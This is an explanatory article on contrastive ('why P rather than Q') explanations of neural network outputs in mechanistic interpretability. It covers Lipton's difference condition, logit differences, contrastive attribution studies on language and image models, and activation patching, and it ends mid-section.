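# Contrastive explanations of neural network outputs in mechanistic interpretability

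## Why-questions, alternatives and the parts of a language model

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" by giving a reason why P happened and Q did not. Philosophers of science developed the idea for cases such as illnesses, famines and fires. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field within machine learning, explains the output of a neural network by the parts inside it. Contrastive explanation matters there because the field's main experiment, activation patching, compares a run of the network with an alternative run, which researchers have to choose.

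### Fact, foil and contrast class

In the question "Why P rather than Q?", P is the *fact*, or what happened, and Q is the *foil*, an alternative that did not happen. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton uses these terms in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). A question can have one or more foils, which together form its *contrast class*.

People often leave the foil unsaid. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which surveys research by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to each other, gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The asker may wonder why she did not leave it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is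 just as much a reason for that. The listener has to guess the foil from tone and circumstances, and people are mostly good at it.

Changing the foil can make a right answer wrong even though the causes are the same. Warmth explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India, which an Indian peasant attributes to the drought and a World Health Organization official attributes to the government's failure to stock enough food. On Lipton's reading, they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock enough food explains why the famine occurred in India rather than in other countries.

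The interests of the peasant and the official affect only the choice of foil. Once the foil is "other countries that also had a drought", the drought is the wrong answer, no matter who asks. So one can hold both that explanation depends on interests and that there are facts about which explanations are correct.

### The difference condition

*Contrastive Explanation* starts from a causal view, on which people explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has far too many causes to give them all. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, imagines students who account for a late essay by starting with the Big Bang, which is part of the essay's causal history. The causal view therefore needs a rule for picking out the causes that explain.

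Lipton's *difference condition* requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led up to Q not happening.

His standard case is paresis, a partial paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis. Most people with syphilis never get paresis, so anyone who thinks an explanation should show why the event was to be expected will find "he had syphilis" a weak explanation of Jones's paresis. But syphilis is a good explanation of why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, if Smith never had syphilis, because it is a cause of Jones's illness and nothing in Smith's history corresponds to it. Lipton later added a third man, Doe, who had syphilis but did not get paresis. Syphilis does not explain why Jones rather than Doe has paresis, because both men had syphilis.

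Two rival accounts handle such cases worse. In one, which Lipton traces to the philosopher Dennis Temple, we explain P by itself and then point out that P ruled out Q. But Jones's paresis did not rule out Smith's. The account also implies that switching between foils never changes the answer if P rules out both, and such a switch plainly can.

The other rival comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who explained why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and Monash had invited him. The invitation meets his condition because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton objects that it would still meet the condition if Oxford had invited him too, but then it would not explain why he chose Monash. The difference condition requires the absence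 of a counterpart, here an invitation from Oxford, so the Monash invitation explains his choice only if Oxford did not invite him.

Lipton acknowledged gaps in his account. He had no general definition of "corresponding", and he did not know what to require when the two histories differ in several ways at once, some with opposing effects. The condition is also easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare. If we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell and where we could look for the missing cause.

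On this last gap, he argued that people who compare Jones with Smith would really like to compare Jones with himself, as Jones would have been without paresis. Nobody can observe that, so they use Smith instead. Smith is useful to the degree that his history resembles Jones's, because whatever the two have in common doesn't affect the comparison. Researchers studying a neural network often don't need a substitute, because they can run the same network again and change only one thing. This is close to the experiment that no doctor can do on Jones. Choosing what to change, and what to change it to, is a separate problem.

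### Three kinds of contrast

The paresis question compares two men, but why-questions can make other comparisons too. Miller takes a classification of them from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber. A *P-contrast* is between properties of one object (why does *a* have property P rather than property Q?). An *O-contrast* is between objects (why does *a* have P while *b* has Q?). A *T-contrast* is between times (why does *a* have P now, when it had Q then?). Khalifa, a philosopher who defends contrastive theories, distinguishes O-contrasts from P-contrasts with two questions, why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry and why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. John's idleness might answer the first question, but it is irrelevant to the second.

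All three kinds have a version for language models. A language model is a network that takes a text, the *prompt*, and scores every *token* (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the prompt is "The key to the cabinets" and the model scores "is" highest.

The P-contrast is then why "is" rather than "are", for one prompt, one run and two candidate tokens. A good part of the answer seems to be that "key" is singular. If the foil is "was", the singular noun no longer helps explain the choice, because it favours "was" as much as "is", and the answer has to involve something about tense instead.

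The O-contrast requires a second prompt. For example, we can ask why the model gives "is" after "The key to the cabinets" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinets". The network and its weights (the numbers set in training) are the same in both runs. The question has the same form as the paresis case, with the two prompts in place of the two patients.

The T-contrast is the question of why the model gives "is" after training when it did not before. The prompt stays the same and the weights differ, so the answer must include something that training changed. The other two questions take the weights as given.

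The P-contrast and the O-contrast are easy to confuse because both are about "is" and "are". Suppose part of the model raises the score of "is" by the same amount on every prompt, because "is" is more common than "are" in the training text. That part helps explain why the model gives "is" rather than "are" after "The key to the cabinets", but not why the two prompts get different verbs, since its effect is the same on both. The difference condition rules this part out, just as it rules out syphilis when the foil is Doe.

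Miller distinguishes two things that writers call "counterfactual", an alternative outcome and a situation in which a supposed cause is missing. A foil is an alternative outcome, such as "are" in the example. "The keys to the cabinets" is a *counterfactual prompt*, an altered input that a researcher compares with the original. A researcher can change the foil without changing the counterfactual prompt, and vice versa.

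Most of the writers in the survey accept that all why-questions have a foil, but Van Bouwel and Weber do not. They recognise a fourth sort of question, the *plain fact* question "Why does *a* have P?", which people ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. A good answer follows an unbroken causal chain and makes no comparison. Miller reports Lipton's reply that making this question contrastive, with "not P" as the foil, amounts to asking for all the causes of P, which people hardly ever want.

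### From a prompt to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens from a vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. It then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, so each position in the prompt has its own vector. The rest of the network works by adding to these vectors. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*.

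The model does this adding in a stack of *layers*, a dozen in a small model and often many more in a large one. In the standard design, each layer has *attention heads*, which carry information from one position to another, and an *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. At each position, an attention head computes a set of proportions over that position and the ones before it, draws information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the running sum. At "cabinets", for example, a head might draw mainly on "key" and so bring the information that the subject is singular to the position where the model predicts the next token. The MLP layer passes the vector at each position through many simple units called *neurons*, each of which activates more or less strongly, and adds the result to the running sum.

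If one ignores some rescaling steps, the vector at the last position therefore ends up as

final vector = starting vector + the outputs of all attention heads + the outputs of all MLP layers.

The formula makes the parts look more independent than they are. Each part computes its output from the running sum of what the earlier parts have added, so an attention head in an early layer can affect the result through its own term in the sum, by changing what the later parts add, or in both ways.

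The last step turns the final vector into scores. The network holds one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and it multiplies the final vector with each of them. The resulting number is the token's *logit*, its raw score. A function called *softmax* then converts the logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … ], with one term in the sum for every token in the vocabulary.

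Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 15 for "is", 14 for "was" and 13 for "are". Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to every logit would leave these probabilities unchanged, since the common factor of exp(100) cancels, so only the differences between logits matter. A difference of 2 makes "is" about 7.4 times as probable as "are" (exp(2) ≈ 7.4), whatever the other logits are. The probability of "is", however, depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

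A program generates text by picking a token, adding it to the prompt and running the network again. It picks either the most probable token or a random one, sampled according to the probabilities. The parts of the network can explain the logits, but when the pick is random, they can't explain why "was" came up this time rather than "is".

### Components, circuits and what the weights leave open

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as understanding how language models produce their behaviour through the roles their parts play. Their example is a model that refuses a user's request, perhaps because of an internal representation of toxicity, or perhaps merely because the request mentions some demographic group. The output is the same in both cases, but the first model is much more likely to behave well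 on new requests, and researchers can tell the two apart only by looking inside the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, connect this aim with what philosophers of biology and neuroscience call a mechanism, a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon.

A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. Its *activation* is the value it takes when the network runs on a given input. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt, activations change from prompt to prompt.

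*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that early work looked for and found single neurons that responded to concepts a human could recognise. But a network may also spread a concept over many neurons. Researchers now train a second, smaller tool, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's activations as combinations of a few learned *features* from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons.

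A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given behaviour. *Circuit discovery* is the search for one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the search for a minimal part of the network's computation that is responsible for a specific behaviour. The part has to be minimal because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the network's whole computation, taken as a single cause, would trivially account for everything the network does. They want an explanation that covers as much as possible with as few non-trivial causes as possible.

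Anyone who has a language model's weights and the prompt can calculate every activation and every logit, so a newcomer may wonder what is left to explain. The *Deductive-Nomological* model, the standard account of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, would have counted this calculation as a complete explanation. On that account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular conditions. Lipton remarked that such a deduction is enormously hard to produce for anything in the real world, and suggested trying it for Lewis's trip to Monash. For a language model, the calculation is already such a deduction, with the weights and the arithmetic as its premises.

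But Lipton also argued that such a deduction may be of little use to the person who has it. In his example, the owner of a car that belches black smoke is given a full deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. Many of the causes in the deduction are also causes of the car's running at all, and removing one of those would stop the engine along with the smoke. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. The weights of a language model present the same problem. They include whatever led the model to produce "is" rather than "are", but also everything that enables it to produce an English verb there, or any English at all, with nothing to distinguish the two.

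A second reason is that a description can refer to a cause without explaining its effect. If someone asks why a building burned down, "because of the event on page 17 of the accident report" may refer to the true cause, decayed insulation, and still explain nothing. According to Lipton, a good description names the feature that made the difference. The building would still have burned without the report, but not without the insulation's decay. Similarly, "because weight number 40,112,873 is 0.031" may identify a real cause without showing what that cause contributes.

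These arguments show that a list of weights is not itself an answer, but not that the weights lack the information needed to derive one. With enough calculation, one could presumably use them to answer any contrastive question, whatever the foil. On this view, the foil is a tool for interpreting a causal account that is complete without it, and the example of the smoking car does not refute that.

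### What fixes the alternative?

In the everyday cases, context usually helps to fix the foil. When someone asks about Elizabeth and the door, their tone of voice and their expectation of what she would do help to show which alternative they have in mind. The car has a normal state to compare against, because engineers designed it to run without smoke. When a language model produces "is", every other token in its vocabulary is a possible foil, and there is no obvious limit to the prompts it might have received instead. A researcher looking for the responsible components has to choose among these alternatives. The dispute is over whether anything makes one contrast class the right one for a network.

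One view is that the investigator chooses the contrast. This fits a broader idea, which *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) traces to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that the alternatives behind a why-question often depend on context and on the interests of whoever asks. A second view is that the network, its training or its task supplies the contrast, so an investigator can get the contrast class wrong. A third is that a full causal account needs no chosen contrast. This view can draw on Lewis's thesis in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history.

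## Explaining one output rather than another

A researcher explaining a language model's output can choose either an alternative output token or an alternative prompt for comparison. Alternative tokens are easier to examine because the vocabulary is finite and every token in it already has a logit in the run under study, so the comparison needs no second prompt.

### Why a single logit is not enough

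To explain why a model gives "is" after "The key to the cabinets", a researcher could look for whatever raised the logit of "is". But since adding the same number c to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, a logit of 15 may belong to a near-certain token or to a hopeless one, depending on the other logits. A logit difference survives the shift, and it has a fixed meaning in terms of probabilities:

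z(P) − z(Q) = log [p(P) / p(Q)].

The number c can also vary from input to input, and this causes trouble for a whole family of explanation methods. Gradient methods measure how much a score would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and often display the result as a heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed what happens when the score is a single logit. Take a classifier and add g(x), any function of the input x, to all of its logits. The new classifier gives the same probabilities as the old one on every input, but the gradient of each logit is now

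∇z(i) + ∇g(x).

Since g can be almost anything, so can the gradient. Two classifiers that always give the same output can therefore have completely different heatmaps. The gradient of z(P) − z(Q) doesn't depend on g, because g(x) cancels.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering VGG19, an image classifier, without changing its softmax outputs. Heatmaps drawn from the altered network's logits with Grad-CAM, a gradient method, were strongly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner of the image. Heatmaps drawn from its probabilities did not change.

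Normally trained networks are not tampered with in this way, and their logit gradients look orderly even though nothing in the classifier's output requires it. Srinivas and Fleuret found this puzzling and proposed that a softmax classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. If we read exp(z(i)) as proportional to the probability of the input given class i, and all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the softmax formula. Under this reading, the gradient of one logit shows what would make the input more typical of that class. A single logit may therefore carry information about what makes an input typical of a class, but this doesn't explain why the network favored that class over another. For example, the features that make a photograph typical of a beagle can make it just as typical of a foxhound.

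Another way to avoid the problem is to explain the log-probability of the fact instead of its logit. The shift doesn't change the log-probability, but explaining it amounts to contrasting the fact with all the other tokens at once, weighted by their probabilities.

### Two components and two foils

Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and only two components of the model, A and B, affect the logits of three candidate tokens:

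| | "Paris" | "Rome" | "the" | "Paris" minus "Rome" | "Paris" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Component B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A seems to favour names of cities, and B seems to favour Paris over Rome. B fully explains why the model gives "Paris" rather than "Rome", but A contributes three quarters of the difference when the foil is "the".

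Removing each component in turn confirms this. Without A, "Paris" is still 7.4 times as probable as "Rome", while without B the two are equally probable. With both components present, "Paris" is about 55 times as probable as "the". That ratio falls to 2.7 without A but only to 20 without B.

A researcher who looked only at the logit of "Paris" would credit A with 3 and B with 1. These figures match those for the foil "the" only because neither component adds anything to the logit of "the" in this example. If A added 0, 0 and −3 instead of 3, 3 and 0, every probability would stay the same, and so would the last two columns of the table. But A would contribute nothing to the logit of "Paris", and B would rank first.

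In the case of "Rome", A is like Monash's invitation to Lewis if Oxford had invited him too. It supports the fact and the foil equally, so it cannot explain why one happened rather than the other. The subtraction also suggests how to handle a case that Lipton left open, in which several differences have opposing effects. Each component has a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up to the total.

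A component's contribution to "Paris" over "the" equals its contribution to "Paris" over "Rome" plus its contribution to "Rome" over "the" (0 + 3 for A, and 2 − 1 for B). Once we know each component's contribution to every token relative to a single reference token, we can therefore calculate its contribution to any pair. A single run gives us the answers for every contrast, at least for the direct contributions in the table, and the choice of foil determines which of them we read. The table leaves out the effects that A and B have by changing the output of later components.

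### From classifiers to language models

Researchers applied contrastive explanations to text classifiers before they applied them to language models. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) projected a classifier's vector representation of its input onto a smaller space that keeps only what separates the fact from the foil. If the last layer is linear, the difference between two class scores depends on the vector only through its component along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, so the rest of the vector does not affect the choice between those classes.

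Jacovi and colleagues then removed a feature of the input, either a stretch of text or a more abstract concept, and compared the model's probabilities before and after. The comparison shows which label the feature is useful for, and against which other label. They tested the method on BIOS, a set of short biographies from which a model predicts the person's occupation, and on natural language inference, in which a model judges how two sentences are logically related. On both, they ranked the features behind a decision separately for each alternative label. They left contrasts with several alternative labels at once to future work.

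A classifier for either task has far fewer labels than a language model has tokens. According to Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, this is why ordinary explanations of language models are so uninformative. A model has to get the part of speech, number, tense and meaning of the next word right, and an ordinary explanation combines the evidence for all of these. Yin and Neubig gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Non-contrastive methods usually pick out the last word of the prompt, "from", which rules out verbs that don't end in "-ing" but doesn't separate "barking" from "crying" or "walking". In the contrastive explanations, the important word was "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

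Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods by replacing the score of the fact with the difference between the scores of fact and foil. In *gradient × input*, for example, the contrastive score of an input token is

S*(i) = ∇ᵢ [q(fact) − q(foil)] · x(i),

where x(i) is the vector of the token, q is the model's output for a candidate, and the gradient is taken with respect to x(i). In *input erasure*, they set x(i) to zero and measured how much further the fact's output fell than the foil's. The third method uses only the size of the gradient, so it shows that a token matters without showing which candidate it favours.

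Yin and Neubig first checked whether contrastive explanations pick out the words that determine which form is grammatical. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ minimally, one acceptable and one not. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", for example, "sketch" determines that the verb is "doesn't" rather than "don't". They wrote rules to find the deciding word in 12 types of pair, then scored each method by taking the rank it gave that word and averaging 1/rank, so that 1 is a perfect score. Contrastive erasure scored 0.65 for GPT-2 and 0.71 for GPT-Neo, a similar model. Ordinary erasure scored 0.61 and 0.64, and random rankings scored 0.58 and 0.59. The improvement over ordinary erasure was modest, and was mostly larger when the deciding word was further from the verb or pronoun it determined.

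When the model chose the wrong word, neither kind of explanation did clearly better. This is only weak evidence against the explanations, because the test compares them with the evidence an English speaker ought to use, and a model that makes a grammatical mistake may not have used that evidence.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations helped people predict the model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 would favour, making 4,000 guesses in all. Yin and Neubig balanced the examples so that the model was right half the time and students could not do well simply by choosing the correct word. The students guessed correctly 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with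 contrastive erasure 64.6%. The improvements from the contrastive versions were statistically significant, but only about 1.5 percentage points each.

When the model was wrong, the students' accuracy was close to chance, at 52.3% with either contrastive method and 48.3% with no explanation. They also called contrastive erasure useful in 65% of cases, against 47% for ordinary erasure, a much larger gap than in their accuracy. The task favours contrastive explanations because choosing between two words is already a contrastive question.

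Yin and Neubig also examined how explanations change with the foil. They kept the fact fixed, computed explanations against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the fact was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "black", one group consisted mostly of colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". The model seems to use one kind of evidence to choose "black" over "green" and another to choose it over "Asian". Many foils lead to much the same explanation, so the choice of foil may be less arbitrary than the size of the vocabulary suggests. Some groups were less coherent, such as one for "back" that contained "the", "to", "a", "in" and similar common words with little in common except frequency.

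### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

In these tests, researchers supplied the fact and the foil as a ready-made pair. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, took on the harder case in which a model fails at a realistic task and nobody has said what the foil is. Their fact is the token at which the output goes wrong, and their foil is a token that would have put it right. They explain the difference

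Δℓ = ℓ(error) − ℓ(foil) = h · [w(error) − w(foil)],

where ℓ is a logit, h is the final vector at the position in question, and w is the vector the network stores for each token. To divide this number among the parts of the input they used *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It begins with the number at the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, among the activations that produced it, until every token in the text so far has a score. Positive scores favour the error and negative scores favour the foil. Tan and colleagues also built *attribution graphs*, which trace how these scores pass from one layer to the next.

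To find the error token, they looked for the earliest token at which the output goes wrong. Four large language models each proposed one, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models named exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%. The looser figure is less reassuring because a token three places away has a different set of candidates, so explaining it means answering a different question.

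For the foil, they took the highest-ranked token that would lead to a better continuation from the model's ten most probable tokens at that position. If there was none, they tried the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. They also required that replacing the error with the foil bring the output back to a correct course (the *recovery criterion*). Finally, Δℓ had to be greater than 1. Numerical rounding can change a logit difference by about 0.5, and a difference above 1 means that the model assigns the error at least 2.7 times the probability of the foil.

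Most failures did not survive this procedure:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average length in tokens | Share with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

The main obstacle was finding a valid foil. Tan and colleagues found none for about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 and for more than a third on the other two benchmarks (their breakdown doesn't exactly match the shares in the table). On EvalPlus they lost an even larger share, 43%, because they could not identify the error token.

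Only tokens that met the task's standard of correctness could serve as the foil, and the choice among them was usually based on the model's own ranking. This gives the researcher much less freedom than choosing from the whole vocabulary would. It also restricts the results to failures that changing one token can repair. If a model can't do the calculation at all, there may be no such token, and the question "why this answer rather than the right one?" then has no foil of the required kind.

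For the clean pairs, the researchers read the scores by hand. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the scores of the input tokens were enough to show what had gone wrong in most cases. The most common fault was that the model gave too little weight to something relevant. In one IFEval case, a user asks for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where the foil was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, as it did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but in Qwen3-0.6B it did not.

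Other cases needed the attribution graph. In one, the prompt told the model to repeat a request and then answer it, with names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of the opening brackets. The input scores did not clearly explain the error, since some tokens with large scores favored "First" and others favored the brackets. In the graph, support for the brackets overtook support for "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in later layers and finished ahead by 5.25.

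A clean pair makes the question precise, but a given method may still not explain the difference between the two outputs. Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with the graph. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of their graphs, which treat the whole vector at a position as one unit, while an error in arithmetic may depend on individual neurons. In one case the model had to continue the value of 1.0175 to the 20th power after "1.4", and gave "0" instead of "1". Both candidates are digits in the same place of the same number, so the input words are unlikely to favour either, and the explanation presumably lies in how the network computed the power.

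Whether a failure counts as explained also depends on who reads the scores. Two annotators working independently agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their criteria, they agreed in 88% of 34 cases from EvalPlus.

As a more objective check, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model stopped making the error. This took 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 for a plain gradient method. The result suggests that the scores identify the input tokens that produced the error. It is weaker evidence that they explain why the model chose the error over the foil, because the check counted a change to any other output token as a success.

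An appendix reports a more direct test of the foil's importance. For each of 12 randomly chosen failures, the test used three additional pairs. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error were the same as with the original pair, and the researchers concluded that the choice among plausible foils makes little difference overall. However, 12 cases are few, and the measure is generous because it includes only tokens that favour the error, while a new foil should mostly change which tokens favour the foil. The alternatives were also all plausible, so the change was probably more like swapping "Rome" for "Madrid" than for "the". Like Yin and Neubig's groups, the test suggests that similar foils give similar explanations, but it can't show that very different foils would.

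A T-contrast compares the same model at two times, keeping the pair of tokens fixed while the weights change. Tan and colleagues collected failures from an early stage in the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think and followed the same pairs through later stages. The preference for the error steadily shrank, and the scores of the input tokens shifted towards the foil, with the largest shift between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the first phase. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because they had selected cases that the early version got wrong.

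### Pairs of classes in image models

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. For each class, they extracted ten *concepts*, recurring patterns in the network's activations. They then divided the difference between two classes' logits among the concepts. To show how evidence shared by both classes cancels, they split each concept's contribution into its effect on the fact's logit and its effect on the foil's.

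The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and several concepts raised the logits for both, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled, much like component A in the Paris and Rome example. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network seldom mistakes for a beagle, more of the same concepts clearly favoured "beagle". One concept that ordinarily ranks as important for beagles mattered much less when the foil was a foxhound. Another favoured the foxhound, which a ranking for "beagle" alone would not show.

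Visser and colleagues then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the logit difference in the predicted direction, and by more than removing two random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary rankings was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. But a concept that separates two similar classes need not be specific to them. For example, removing the top concepts for beagle versus foxhound also changed the network's preference for dogs over everything else.

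A method that doesn't take the foil into account may also produce explanations that aren't specific to the fact. In *CASE*, Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025) drew two heatmaps of the same image, for the classes that the network ranked first and second, and measured how many of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. For each method and network, they tested whether the median overlap was below 50%. None of the five existing methods passed on all four networks trained on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM passed on only one. In one of their illustrations, Grad-CAM highlights nearly the same region for "daisy" as for "ant".

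Heatmaps for two classes can overlap for good reason, since the same ears might be evidence for a beagle and against a foxhound, and a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. Still, the problem of similar heatmaps fits the argument about shifts. If the gradients of two logits share a large component, their heatmaps will look alike, even though that component doesn't affect which of the two classes scores higher.

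CASE, Williamson and colleagues' method, removes such shared parts. For contrast, it uses the classes that the network most often confuses with the one under study. It averages their gradients and subtracts whatever lies in the direction of that average. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, which is not very surprising because it was designed to reduce overlap.

Williamson and colleagues therefore also deleted the most prominent pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On the ConvNeXt network, CASE caused significantly larger falls than two of the other methods. On VGG, two others did better than CASE, and on the remaining two networks there was no significant difference. This test doesn't quite match CASE's purpose, because it measures one class against all the others together. Deleting the fur that beagles and foxhounds share can produce a large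 fall, even though that fur explains nothing about the choice between them.

### Minimal changes that flip the prediction

Some computer scientists use "contrastive explanation" in a different sense, which comes from logic. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A formal *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of input features such that changing them, with all other features fixed, can change the prediction. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

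In a formal contrastive explanation, the foil can be any prediction other than the actual one. Suppose a model predicts "is" after "Today the key to the cabinets". Changing "Today" to "Yesterday" yields "was", and changing "key" to "keys" yields "are". If no other word matters, there are two formal contrastive explanations, {Today} and {key}, and one abductive explanation, {Today, key}. In general, every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one.

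The explanation depends on which foil is named. Only "key" explains why the model outputs "is" rather than "are", and only "Today" explains why it outputs "is" rather than "was". If the foil is "were", both words have to change. The formal definition would never return both words together, because changing either one alone is enough to stop the model from outputting "is".

Traditional work of this kind uses raw features such as pixels, and it is hard to apply to large models because the guarantees take a lot of computation. Canizales and colleagues replace pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", which they erase from a network's internal representation of an image. To avoid checking every combination, they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, and they give some experimental support for this. As in the traditional work,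 the foil is any other class.

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) restores the named foil to logic-based explanation, with definitions that draw on Lipton's difference condition. An explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog consists of a formula true of the cat, a matching formula true of the dog, and a third that states what the two share. Together the formulas must be as short as possible, with as much as possible in the shared part. "Cannot fly" is true of both animals, so it would belong to the shared part if it appeared at all. These definitions give a precise meaning, for descriptions in logic, to "corresponding", which Lipton could not define in general.

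Geibinger and colleagues also define versions that explain why a single object has one property and not another. But they prove that, even for simple propositional formulas, the main problems are at a level of difficulty that most computer scientists believe is above the class NP. Exact answers of this kind are therefore unlikely to be feasible for a whole language model.

Unlike a logit difference, a formal explanation depends on what may replace each feature. If only "lock" may replace "key", the model still gives "is", so {key} is no longer an explanation. Naming "are" as the foil does not determine which other prompts count as alternatives.

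## How activation patching and circuit analysis answer a contrastive question

To explain an output by the parts of the network that produced it, researchers usually choose a second prompt as well as a foil. Activation patching uses both. The researcher runs the model on the two prompts, replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers also call this *causal tracing*, *interchange intervention* or *resample ablation*.

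### Three runs and a metric

Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know why it gives "Paris" rather than "Rome". The counterfactual prompt should be similar to the clean prompt but lead to the foil, "Rome", so "The Colosseum is in the city of" is a natural choice. The experiment has four steps, shown below with invented numbers.

1. *Clean run.* Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, save all activations and record the metric, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It is +4.
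2. *Counterfactual run.* Do the same with the Colosseum prompt. The metric is −4.
3. *Patched run.* Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one attention head's activation with the one saved from the counterfactual run. The later parts of the network then work from the altered running sum. The metric is +1.
4. *Comparison.* Changing the whole prompt moved the metric by 8, and changing this one activation moved it by 3. The head therefore carries (4 − 1) / (4 − (−4)) = 3/8 of the change.

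The researcher repeats the last two steps for every component of interest. The shares don't have to add up to 1, because patching one head also changes what later heads compute.

The metric could also be the probability of "Paris" or its rank among all tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) studies how such choices affect the results. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. Components add to logits, so a component's effect on a logit difference is roughly the same whatever the other components contribute. Its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

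The logit difference can also make a patch that merely damages the model look important. If the patch leaves the model with no preference between the two cities, the logit difference becomes 0, which would count as half the change by the arithmetic above. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the separate logits to see whether a patch favours one answer or only suppresses the other.

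### A different question about the same sentence

The clean prompt is in English, is about a particular landmark, and concerns the city rather than the country. The counterfactual prompt determines which of these features the experiment varies. *How to think about activation patching* describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of which are in use on any given input. If the two prompts are closely matched, most of these circuits behave the same way in both runs, so patching doesn't detect them.

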